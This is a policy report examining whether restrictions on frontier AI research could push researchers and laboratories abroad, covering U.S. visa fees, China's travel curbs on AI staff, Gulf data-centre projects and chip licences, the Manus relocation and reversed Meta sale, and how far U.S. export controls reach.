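In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee was to last a year unless he extended it. An H-1B visa initially covers three years, so the fee comes to about $33,000 for each year of work. A leading AI company can easily pay that for a researcher it wants badly, but a university or small start-up may hire someone else or leave the person abroad.

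Under guidance issued that October, the fee did not apply to people already in the United States who extended their visas or changed status there. It therefore did more to discourage new arrivals than to push out existing staff. It may have kept some people from leaving, since a researcher who gave up a visa and later wanted to return could need a new petition. Over time, fewer arrivals would mean more skilled people abroad whom a haven could hire without persuading anyone to leave America.

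Foreign offices make it easier to move research abroad because the employer already has a legal entity, a payroll and a team there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Europe and Asia. In late 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office and opened an office in the city, so they did not have to relocate. Meta hired all three the following year. An office that starts with a few people can grow if rules tighten at home, but if a team in Zurich trains its models on chips in Texas, part of the research is still in the United States.

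OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta, like OpenAI, is based in California, but a foreign government that wanted a laboratory badly enough could match those offers for a few people.

China can offer frontier work as well as pay. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan said that China had many opportunities at the forefront of AI by 2025, up from very few ten years earlier. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang traced, founded Moonshot AI, one of China's leading model developers. So even a few departures can matter a great deal, depending on who leaves.

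### China's limits on leaving

China also restricts movement in the other direction. It has long controlled foreign travel by executives of state firms and by scientists in sensitive fields. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. According to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carries the report, officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. The curbs cover founders, researchers and executives. Officials had separately barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while investigating its sale to Meta.

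In September, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, officials extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip-making executives, even for short trips. A researcher whose family must stay behind is much less likely to leave for good. The measures are not a blanket ban, and it was unclear how many families they covered.

From 15 September 2026, a published regulation also lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving China if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. In Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), bans for several other offences last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. Officials need not tell the person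 about the ban if that could affect national security. The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, point out that the regulation does not require citizens in general to seek approval before travelling. The approval system for AI staff is a separate practice, and its full scope is not public.

The controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to move their people abroad, but they could also leave China with fewer recruits. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. A Chinese-born researcher in California who is thinking of going home must now consider whether they could leave again. If an American ban pushed such researchers out, some might therefore prefer Singapore or London to Beijing.

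The United States would have difficulty copying this system. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the government cannot take away without due process. The court later let the government revoke a former intelligence officer's passport on national-security grounds, but a permit system for thousands of private-sector engineers would go much further.

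### How many people would a new laboratory need?

Several laboratories reached or approached the frontier with a few hundred people. Altman said OpenAI had 375 employees in January 2023, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the GPT-4 technical report lists about 280 authors. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had about 160 employees when it released Claude 2 in July 2023. DeepSeek's V3 model came close to the best American models in December 2024, and its report lists about 200 authors.

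xAI grew from an even smaller core. It announced a founding team of 12, including Elon Musk, in July 2023, and 19 months later released Grok 3, which was competitive with the leading models. By then it had hired many more people and built one of the world's largest computing clusters.

These figures suggest that about 150 to 400 people could rebuild a frontier effort if they had enough money and compute. The estimate is rough because author lists can include part-time contributors and omit support staff, while company headcounts include people who do no research. It also describes the frontier of 2023 and 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown to thousands of employees, though many of them sell or support products. AI systems also now do some work that once needed researchers.

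Not all of those people would have to emigrate. Anthropic and xAI each started with a small experienced group and hired the rest, but in a region full of suitable candidates. A group that moved to a country with few AI engineers would have to bring more of its staff or train local hires, which could add years. In London or Singapore, it could hire more of its staff locally.

Whether the emigrants went to the same place would matter as much as how many left. Suppose a ban affected 2,000 researchers and 10% of them emigrated. If all 200 joined one well-funded laboratory, they might be enough to restart the work. If they spread evenly across ten countries, most of the groups of 20 would struggle to train a frontier model.

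If Carnegie's sample is representative, about 8,800 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference worked in the United States. Even 200 departures would be just over 2% of that group, and national talent statistics could easily miss them.

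## Could the Gulf states or other new hubs host restricted AI work?

Researchers who left the United States would need a host with chips and power. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are obvious candidates because they have money and energy and are trying hard to attract AI companies. But in November 2026 most of their large AI sites were under construction or planned, and the United States placed conditions on their access to the best chips.

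### What the Gulf has built

At the end of 2024, the Gulf states had about 1,000 MW of data-centre capacity installed or under construction, according to an industry count cited in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026). Most of it was for ordinary cloud computing. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each had about 40% of the total, and Qatar had 10%.

The largest project since then is a planned 5,000 MW campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

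The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1,000 MW site for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, put the site's compute at zero. Epoch AI expected the first 200 MW to be running in December, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, about 23% as many as Colossus 2, and the whole site to be running in early 2028, with about 2 million. If the compute of the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months, Stargate UAE will have less than half as much compute as that site by then.

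These dates are uncertain. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, and UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, a promotional article, had given the third quarter of 2026 as the date for the first 200 MW.

Saudi Arabia aims to build 6,600 MW of data centre capacity within a decade, mainly through Humain, a state-owned AI company. Humain received its first high-end American chips in January 2026, but its large sites are at an earlier stage than Stargate UAE. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that builders have started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1,500 MW campus in Neom, a new city on the Red Sea coast. Humain's first customer there, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. The first phase is due to open in the last quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s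 first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October Humain was still seeking a builder for a separate 100 MW site in Riyadh.

Humain plans to add about 27,000 Nvidia chips, using up to 84 MW, from late 2026 through 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer will take 50 MW of that, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

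The Saudi state is spending heavily on power connections. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans that a state fund agreed in November to make to Humain. One provides up to $293 million for chips that will use about 25 MW. The other provides up to $373 million for grid connections that could supply 1,000 MW, forty times as much power.

Qatar started later. Its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI infrastructure company, Qai, in December 2025, and Qai announced a $20 billion venture with the investment firm Brookfield. Alexander estimates that the $20 billion would pay for several thousand megawatts, but the venture is still only a plan.

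### Training models or running them

The same chips can train new models or run finished ones, but training a frontier model takes a very large number of them in one place. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a 100 MW data centre as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. By that standard, the Riyadh site, the first phase at Neom and the 84 MW expansion are too small, while the first phase of Stargate UAE could be large enough.

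Even so, most of the stated plans for Gulf sites involve running finished models. Larry Ellison, chairman of G42's partner Oracle, said Stargate UAE would be able to connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive hopes to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The American company Luma AI said Humain's new chips would let it run some of its models in Saudi Arabia. Amazon's Saudi data centres will offer general cloud services, and Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, expected them to open by the end of the year.

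Geography also favours this use. Many undersea cables between Europe, Asia and Africa pass through or near the Gulf, so a model there can respond quickly to users on all three continents. As Alexander points out, this speed does not matter for training. But OpenAI could still switch its chips in Abu Dhabi to research.

### What the Gulf states gave for American chips

In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim recalls that the United States tightened its chip controls on the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2023. Late that year, G42 decided to drop its Chinese partners. It removed Huawei equipment from its data centres and sold its stake in ByteDance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. The Biden administration still held back the best chips and, according to Alexander, seems to have approved only mid-range ones, for Microsoft's own data centres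 in the UAE.

President Trump's visit in May 2025 led to a broader deal. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026).

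Alexander reports that the agreements between the governments require G42 and Humain to keep these chips in data centres that American companies operate. It is not yet clear how strictly this will apply at Neom, where Humain owns the campus and its first customer is Dutch.

Licences could also slow construction. Epoch AI infers from reports of the UAE agreement that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. If these are similar to the chips at Colossus 2, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, a year's allowance would equal about 250,000 H100s, almost exactly what Stargate UAE needs for its first 200 MW. To finish the other 800 MW by early 2028, the site would need a larger allowance or much more powerful chips.

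### How much could a banned laboratory use?

Suppose Congress banned a type of research that OpenAI was doing, and OpenAI wanted to continue it in Abu Dhabi. If the ban applied only to work inside the United States, OpenAI could use the whole site, since it is already the intended user, and its staff could stay in California.

If the ban also covered American companies' work abroad, OpenAI would legally have almost no capacity for that research, because both it and the American company operating the site would have to obey the ban. The laboratory could continue only if a Gulf government took over the chips or G42 broke the terms of its licence.

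The table shows how much compute that might provide and compares each amount with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The last column assumes Parrack's estimate of how compute affects research speed also holds for larger differences in compute.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute | Research speed relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's November 2025 licence | 88,000 | 5% | 22% |
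| G42's and Humain's licences together | 175,000 | 10% | 31% |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 253,000 | 15% | 38% |

The rows may count some of the same chips, because G42 may install its licensed chips at Stargate UAE. The speeds are also overestimates, because a laboratory using seized chips would struggle to get repairs, software support and replacements. The full Stargate UAE would have more compute than OpenAI used in 2025, but the US government could stop chip shipments long before the site was finished.

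A government that hosts a data centre has some power over it because it controls the land and the electricity. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company that runs it is enough to give a government control. Abu Dhabi could shut down Stargate UAE but would struggle to run it without American help.

### How the war with Iran changed the plans

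The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states. The next day an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre in Dubai. Alexander describes this as the first military attack on a large cloud company's data centre. Nearby strikes disrupted another Amazon site in Dubai and one in Bahrain.

Two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the UAE were impaired, which caused outages at major banks and payment services. Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, and its services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target.

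The war also led the UAE to reconsider the design of the campus. Six people told Reuters that officials were revising the plan, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. The first phase was likely to go ahead with extra protection, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Spreading the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy but less useful for frontier training, because chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly. Companies can train across several sites, but it is easier with all the chips in one place. Running models to answer users' questions is easier to spread out, since the sites need little contact with each other.

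Delays could erase the Gulf's main commercial advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. The UAE and the United States ranked highest, largely because companies could build there fastest, in about 22 and 24 months. If the war delayed projects in the UAE by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth. Quick construction is also worth more to a company than cheap Gulf energy. In the American case, a one-year delay reduced a data centre's value by $543 million, while a doubling of electricity prices reduced it by $441 million.

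The war has done less damage to Gulf investment. The region's sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion. Alexander found no announced cancellations of domestic AI projects when he updated his paper during the war. Three weeks into the fighting, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, MGX, confirmed it would join a funding round for OpenAI. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing another financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

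Qatar has less room to spend. Iranian strikes damaged a fifth of its capacity to export liquefied natural gas, and repairs will take at least three years. In March, Alexander forecast, as a rough estimate, that Qatar would run a sizeable budget deficit in 2026.

Gulf states may also find it harder to recruit engineers. Tech recruiters reported a sharp fall in job listings and applications after the war began. Saudi Arabia has one advantage over its neighbours because Neom is about as far from Iran as a site in the Gulf states can be.

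### Haven or extension of American jurisdiction?

The Gulf states could become a haven for restricted research. Their rulers can approve projects quickly, face little public opposition to data centres, and offer skilled foreigners long-term residence. They are also angry with Washington for starting a war they had advised against. A former American envoy quoted by Alexander warned that the Gulf states might seek closer ties with China and Russia.

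The Gulf states have defied American pressure over technology before. Several kept Huawei equipment in their 5G networks even after the United States made removing it a condition of selling F-35 fighter jets to the UAE.

On the other reading, Gulf data centres extend American jurisdiction. Soliman argues that the chip agreements encourage countries to build AI on American infrastructure and follow American security rules. According to Alexander, the phone companies kept Huawei because its 5G equipment was cheaper than its rivals' and about as good, but G42 gave it up because American companies were well ahead in AI. Huawei also makes too few AI chips to replace Nvidia's.

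The Gulf states could lose a lot in a dispute with the United States. In November 2025 investors from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE held $860 billion in American shares, and Gulf funds also own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A ruler who took over an American-operated data centre would risk losing future chip supplies and possibly those investments.

The second reading fits the current evidence better, but it depends on Washington being willing to use its power. American policy on chips for the Gulf changed sharply in 2025. That January, a company linked to G42 bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency firm that President Trump's family mostly owned. Critics worried that such deals had influenced decisions on chip licences, which both governments deny. A president who valued Gulf investment might allow a project in Abu Dhabi to do research that was banned at home.

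American control could also weaken over time as algorithms improve, or if Huawei's output grows enough to offer an alternative.

### Southeast Asia, India and Europe

The United States can quickly cut off a hub's supply of advanced chips, as it did in Malaysia and Singapore. In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department added licensing checks for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and for some uses of overseas data centres, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to close a loophole Chinese companies had used. By 26 November, Nvidia had halted chip shipments to Southeast Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

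Smuggling helps explain the concern about Malaysia. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The new rule targets Chinese users, but Washington could use the same kind of licence to keep chips from an American laboratory that moved abroad.

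Singapore has plenty of capital, courts that investors trust and experienced engineers, but little land for large data centres or power plants. Malaysia has more land but depends more on foreign companies for money and technology.

India was not on the November list, and it has a large AI workforce. It ranked fifth in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model and would rise to second if it could build a year faster. Its main weakness is a shortage of compute. In February 2026, G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras announced an 8-exaflop supercomputer for India (8 billion billion calculations a second). That roughly equals 4,000 to 8,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the calculations, so the machine could support experiments but not frontier training.

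The European Union has capital, skilled researchers and a research exemption in its AI Act. European invitations to Anthropic suggest that a laboratory would be welcome there. But the EU has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. Its programme for very large computing sites had attracted 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, yet nobody had started building one a year later.

Project speed varies widely within the EU. Finland ranked above India in the model, while Germany came last because projects there take the longest. Gulf money is helping France catch up, with MGX backing a planned 1,400 MW campus near Paris.

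Britain is one of the easiest places to hire a research team. But it has few large AI data centres, and as a close American ally it would have strong reasons not to host a project that the United States had banned. If the United States did not object, a laboratory could probably open a London office within months, but a new data centre on the scale of Colossus 2 would take much longer.

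## Have AI companies moved to escape governments?

Several AI companies have moved, or talked of moving, in response to government actions. No government has yet imposed a severe limit on frontier research, but these cases still show how companies respond to other obstacles that governments create. The best-documented case is Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore in 2025. The next year, Beijing undid the company's sale to an American buyer.

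### How Manus left China

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022 and built it with Chinese engineers in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 the company launched Manus, an AI agent that needs little supervision to carry out tasks such as analysing shares or sorting job applications. It was an immediate success, and within weeks Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that valued the company at about $500 million.

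Rules that took effect in January 2025 required American investors to tell the Treasury about certain investments in Chinese AI. According to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025), the Treasury soon asked Benchmark whether the rules covered its investment in Manus. Benchmark's lawyers thought they did not. Manus did not train the models it ran on, which came from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands.

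American restrictions also affected Manus's product. *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that Manus could not get the newest Nvidia chips, and that investors thought it had to leave China to keep using American models such as Claude. The Internet Governance Project (2026) likewise lists access to those models and American investment screening among the reasons for the move.

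The company had registered a Singapore subsidiary in August 2023, but most of its people stayed in China for almost two more years. In June 2025 a co-founder told a conference that the headquarters were now in Singapore. By 8 July the company had transferred more than 40 core technical staff there and begun laying off employees in China, where it had about 120. According to Zhang (2026), the 40 were part of the 120 and the company laid off all the others, which would mean that about a third of the staff moved.

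It is less clear that Manus was escaping Chinese rules. TechNode (2025) mentions possible regulatory uncertainty in China as a reason start-ups were leaving, but Manus told a Chinese news outlet it was reorganising to become more efficient. Zhang thinks the founders already hoped to sell the company for billions of dollars. If they had an American buyer in mind, they had good reason to move their engineers and technology out of China before officials there could object.

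Manus's move differs from the flight that critics of AI restrictions predict. The United States had restricted dealings with companies in China, and Manus escaped those rules by leaving China. An American laboratory fleeing an American ban would have to leave the country that made the rule, along with the investors and chip suppliers that Manus had moved to get closer to.

### How Beijing undid the sale

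For about six months, the move seemed to have worked. In late December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Manus had just passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and most of its employees were in Singapore. Fortune (2025) reported Meta's assurances that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its operations in China.

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). By March officials had summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, according to Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing*. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the sale and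 ordered the parties to reverse it.

*Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026) explains why Manus's registration in Singapore mattered so little. Officials appeared to be asking where the early research had taken place, who had built the product and who would control the technology after the sale. An online shop such as Shein can move its headquarters to Singapore and leave its suppliers in China, but the sensitive asset at Manus was its capacity for research, including its engineers.

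At first it was unclear whether China's order to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus could be carried out. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and that investors such as Tencent had received their share of the price. Angela Zhang, a law professor, told AFP that Beijing cared less about reversing the sale than about warning other entrepreneurs not to transfer sensitive know-how without approval (*How China block of AI deal could stop 'Singapore-washing'*).

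But Meta did reverse the Manus deal. From the beginning of June it barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The original investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reported that Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again and delete some user data. By 2 September it was operating under its founders, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026).

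In October the company raised more than $500 million (S$639 million). Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round and Tencent also invested, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The article also cites a June report that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could later list in Hong Kong.

The move gave Manus better access to American technology and, briefly, an American owner. It did not free the founders from Beijing's control, and the company may formally become partly Chinese again. Business did not obviously suffer, since annualised revenue had reached about $500 million by June. But that growth is weak evidence of how well frontier research would survive a move, because Manus built on other companies' models and could rent its servers.

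### Other companies that left China

Manus was one of many such companies. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video, moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and asked its Chinese investors to sell their stakes to American ones. A former Baidu executive based his start-up, MainFunc, in the United States. Nobody has published a reliable count of such moves, but Tech Brew cites a Reuters report that they are becoming more common.

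Large companies have also moved some AI work out of China. The Financial Times reported in June 2023 that Microsoft was transferring some of its top AI researchers from Beijing to a new laboratory in Vancouver, which could affect 20 to 40 people. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 staff in China to consider transferring abroad, as Washington planned tighter limits on Chinese access to American AI. Microsoft kept its Beijing laboratory open. The wider conflict between the United States and China probably mattered as much as any particular rule.

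ByteDance has kept its base in China, but Asia Times reports that it is expanding its AI capacity in Malaysia to get round American chip controls. This is a clear example of a restriction changing where AI work happens, and ByteDance has far more money than Manus. However, ByteDance gained compute by going abroad, whereas an American laboratory would probably lose it.

Beijing's action against Manus has also affected other start-ups. In March 2026, Chinese officials warned MiroMind, founded by the billionaire Chen Tianqiao, against transferring technology out of the country on its own initiative, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Infinity Compliance. MiroMind then banned its teams from sharing code across the border and kept transfers of people, data and assets to a minimum.

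AESOP Academy (2026), summarising an April Washington Post briefing, describes a fuller departure, in which MiroMind moved its remaining staff out of China and based its operations in Singapore and Redwood City, California. If both accounts are right, the company may have moved its staff out but left some of its code behind. MiroMind also suspended its services in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services*.

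Yang and Osawa's *China’s Probe of Meta’s Manus Purchase Sends Startups Scrambling* found that the investigation had led some start-ups to consider leaving China or moving part of their operations to Singapore. Others, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, were considering reincorporating on the mainland after China extended its reviews to foreign-registered companies with Chinese technology, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*.

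Leaving has become riskier for a company with valuable technology and well-known founders, but a founder with only an idea has more reason to leave immediately. China's travel curbs may similarly drive young engineers to leave early.

### European invitations to Anthropic

In 2026, while Anthropic was in conflict with the US government, politicians in Germany and Austria suggested bringing the company to Europe. The conflict was over who could use Anthropic's models and for what. No law or order limited the research Anthropic could do in the United States.

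Anthropic had worked with the American military since late 2024, under contracts that prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove those prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its services.

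Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for Germany's Social Democrats, responded by writing to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the president of the European Commission. He proposed offering Anthropic a base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich. New European investors, including pension funds, would back the company, and the Commission and leading governments would guarantee to work with it. He told the German broadcaster DW that the plan was unlikely to succeed, but that he wanted to make Europeans think bigger.

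Daniel Abbou, head of the German AI industry association, told DW that he would be delighted if Anthropic came but thought the idea unrealistic. Amazon and Google were among Anthropic's main investors, and it depended on American cloud services and capital markets, so moving could endanger its contracts and funding. Abbou also doubted that losing government work would hurt Anthropic much, because demand for its products was soaring. He preferred a joint research laboratory in Europe, which might also bring home some of the Europeans working for American companies.

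In June, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission to explore establishing Anthropic in the EU. The US Commerce Department had by then ordered the company, on national-security grounds, to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Pröll promised legal certainty, capital and access to the European market. According to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026), he did not say in his letter whether he wanted a subsidiary, a shareholding or something else.

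Pröll was mainly worried that Europeans could lose access to models they relied on. Europe also lacked the computing capacity to host such a company quickly. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a proposed EU law that aims to triple data-centre capacity, but over five to seven years.

Anthropic fought the military blacklisting in court and stayed in the United States, where it rented more compute during 2026, including much of xAI's. Its choice is evidence that a leading laboratory will accept a serious dispute with its government, and the possible loss of billions of dollars in business, rather than give up its American suppliers and investors. But Anthropic could still do its research at home, so it did not have to decide what it would do if that research became illegal.

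### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. That September OpenAI announced a new office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

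Altman's remark was about selling and running products in Europe. OpenAI did its main research in San Francisco, so by leaving the EU it would have lost European customers without moving that research. Something similar had already happened on a small scale in March 2023, when the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, while its researchers carried on as before.

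In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because it found European regulation too unpredictable. It kept its AI laboratory in Paris, where many of the researchers behind its first Llama model had worked.

Companies made a different argument in California, where a bill did apply to how they developed models. In 2024 state legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, but he did not announce that OpenAI itself would leave.

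Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving California would not help, because the bill covered any developer that did business there. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all kept their headquarters in California.

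OpenAI's most serious reported discussion of leaving California was about its corporate restructuring, not a safety bill. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed relocating if state officials blocked their plan to turn the company into a more conventional business. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The following month California's attorney general announced that he would not oppose a revised plan, and that OpenAI had committed to stay in the state as a condition of their agreement.

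These outcomes suggest discounting corporate threats, but they do not prove that every threat was a bluff. A threat may help weaken a rule, and then nobody learns whether the company would have left under the original version. Time magazine found that OpenAI lobbied in 2022 to soften the EU's AI Act, and that some of the changes it wanted appeared in later drafts. Kwon's prediction about SB 1047 was also never tested, because Newsom vetoed the bill.

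### When companies do move the work

Amazon carried out a threat to take research abroad. In December 2014 it warned the US aviation regulator that it would move more of its delivery-drone research to other countries unless it could soon test outdoors in the US. In March 2015 the Guardian reported that Amazon was already testing in British Columbia, about 600 metres from the American border. The regulator had just approved one of Amazon's drones for testing, but Amazon said the model was already obsolete.

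The regulator granted broader permission within weeks, and Amazon went on to test in Britain as well. The restriction had moved some research abroad, but that research needed little more than a field and some drones. Amazon kept its main engineering base in Seattle.

In 2025 the Swiss company Proton, which sells encrypted email and an AI assistant called Lumo, announced that it would move most of its servers out of Switzerland because of proposed surveillance rules. It moved Lumo first, before Switzerland had adopted the rules. But Proton runs models trained by others, so it needed far less equipment than a frontier developer would.

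### How much can a few cases show?

Even if a few companies all stay put, the risk of flight could still be high. Suppose five leading laboratories faced the same ban and each independently had a 45% chance of leaving. There would still be about a 5% chance that all five stayed (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The actual record is weaker evidence, because none of these laboratories has faced a ban.

The cases are also a poor sample. Reporters are more likely to notice a $2 billion sale or a letter to the European Commission than a company putting its next research team in London. The companies that left China also differ from American laboratories. Most were smaller, and many depended on foreign models, investors or customers.

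The direction of the moves is more informative than their number. Manus, HeyGen and ByteDance all went abroad for things they lacked at home, such as American capital, models or chips. The same needs would tend to keep an American laboratory in the United States. A ban could change that, because American chips would not help a laboratory with the banned work if it could not legally use them for it.

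## Can a government's rules follow AI work abroad?

China undid the sale of Manus after the company had left, partly because it had barred two co-founders from leaving the country. The United States has much less control over where its engineers travel, but it can act beyond its borders by restricting exports of chips and technology, some kinds of work by its citizens, and payments and investments that involve foreigners. It designed these restrictions mainly for use against China and other adversaries, so they are less suited to an American laboratory that moves to London.

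### Moving and replacing chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most American export controls. Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, "sending or taking" an item out of the country in any manner is an export, even without a sale, so a laboratory that shipped its own servers to its own building in Norway would be exporting them. But the regulations don't require a licence for every item they cover. Whether the laboratory needs one depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose.

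In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added licence checks for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. China and the Gulf states already needed licences. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

For the five new countries, the rule exempts chips going to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files reports. An American laboratory could therefore send chips to its Singapore subsidiary without a licence, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters to Singapore. Officials wrote this condition to stop chips reaching China, but it also penalises a company for leaving American jurisdiction. Britain, France and Japan are not on the list, so a laboratory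 can currently ship chips there without a licence.

A laboratory might instead leave its old chips behind and order new ones from Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to an advanced chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that depends on equipment made with them. American regulations can therefore cover a chip that TSMC makes for a data centre in Norway, even if the chip never enters the United States.

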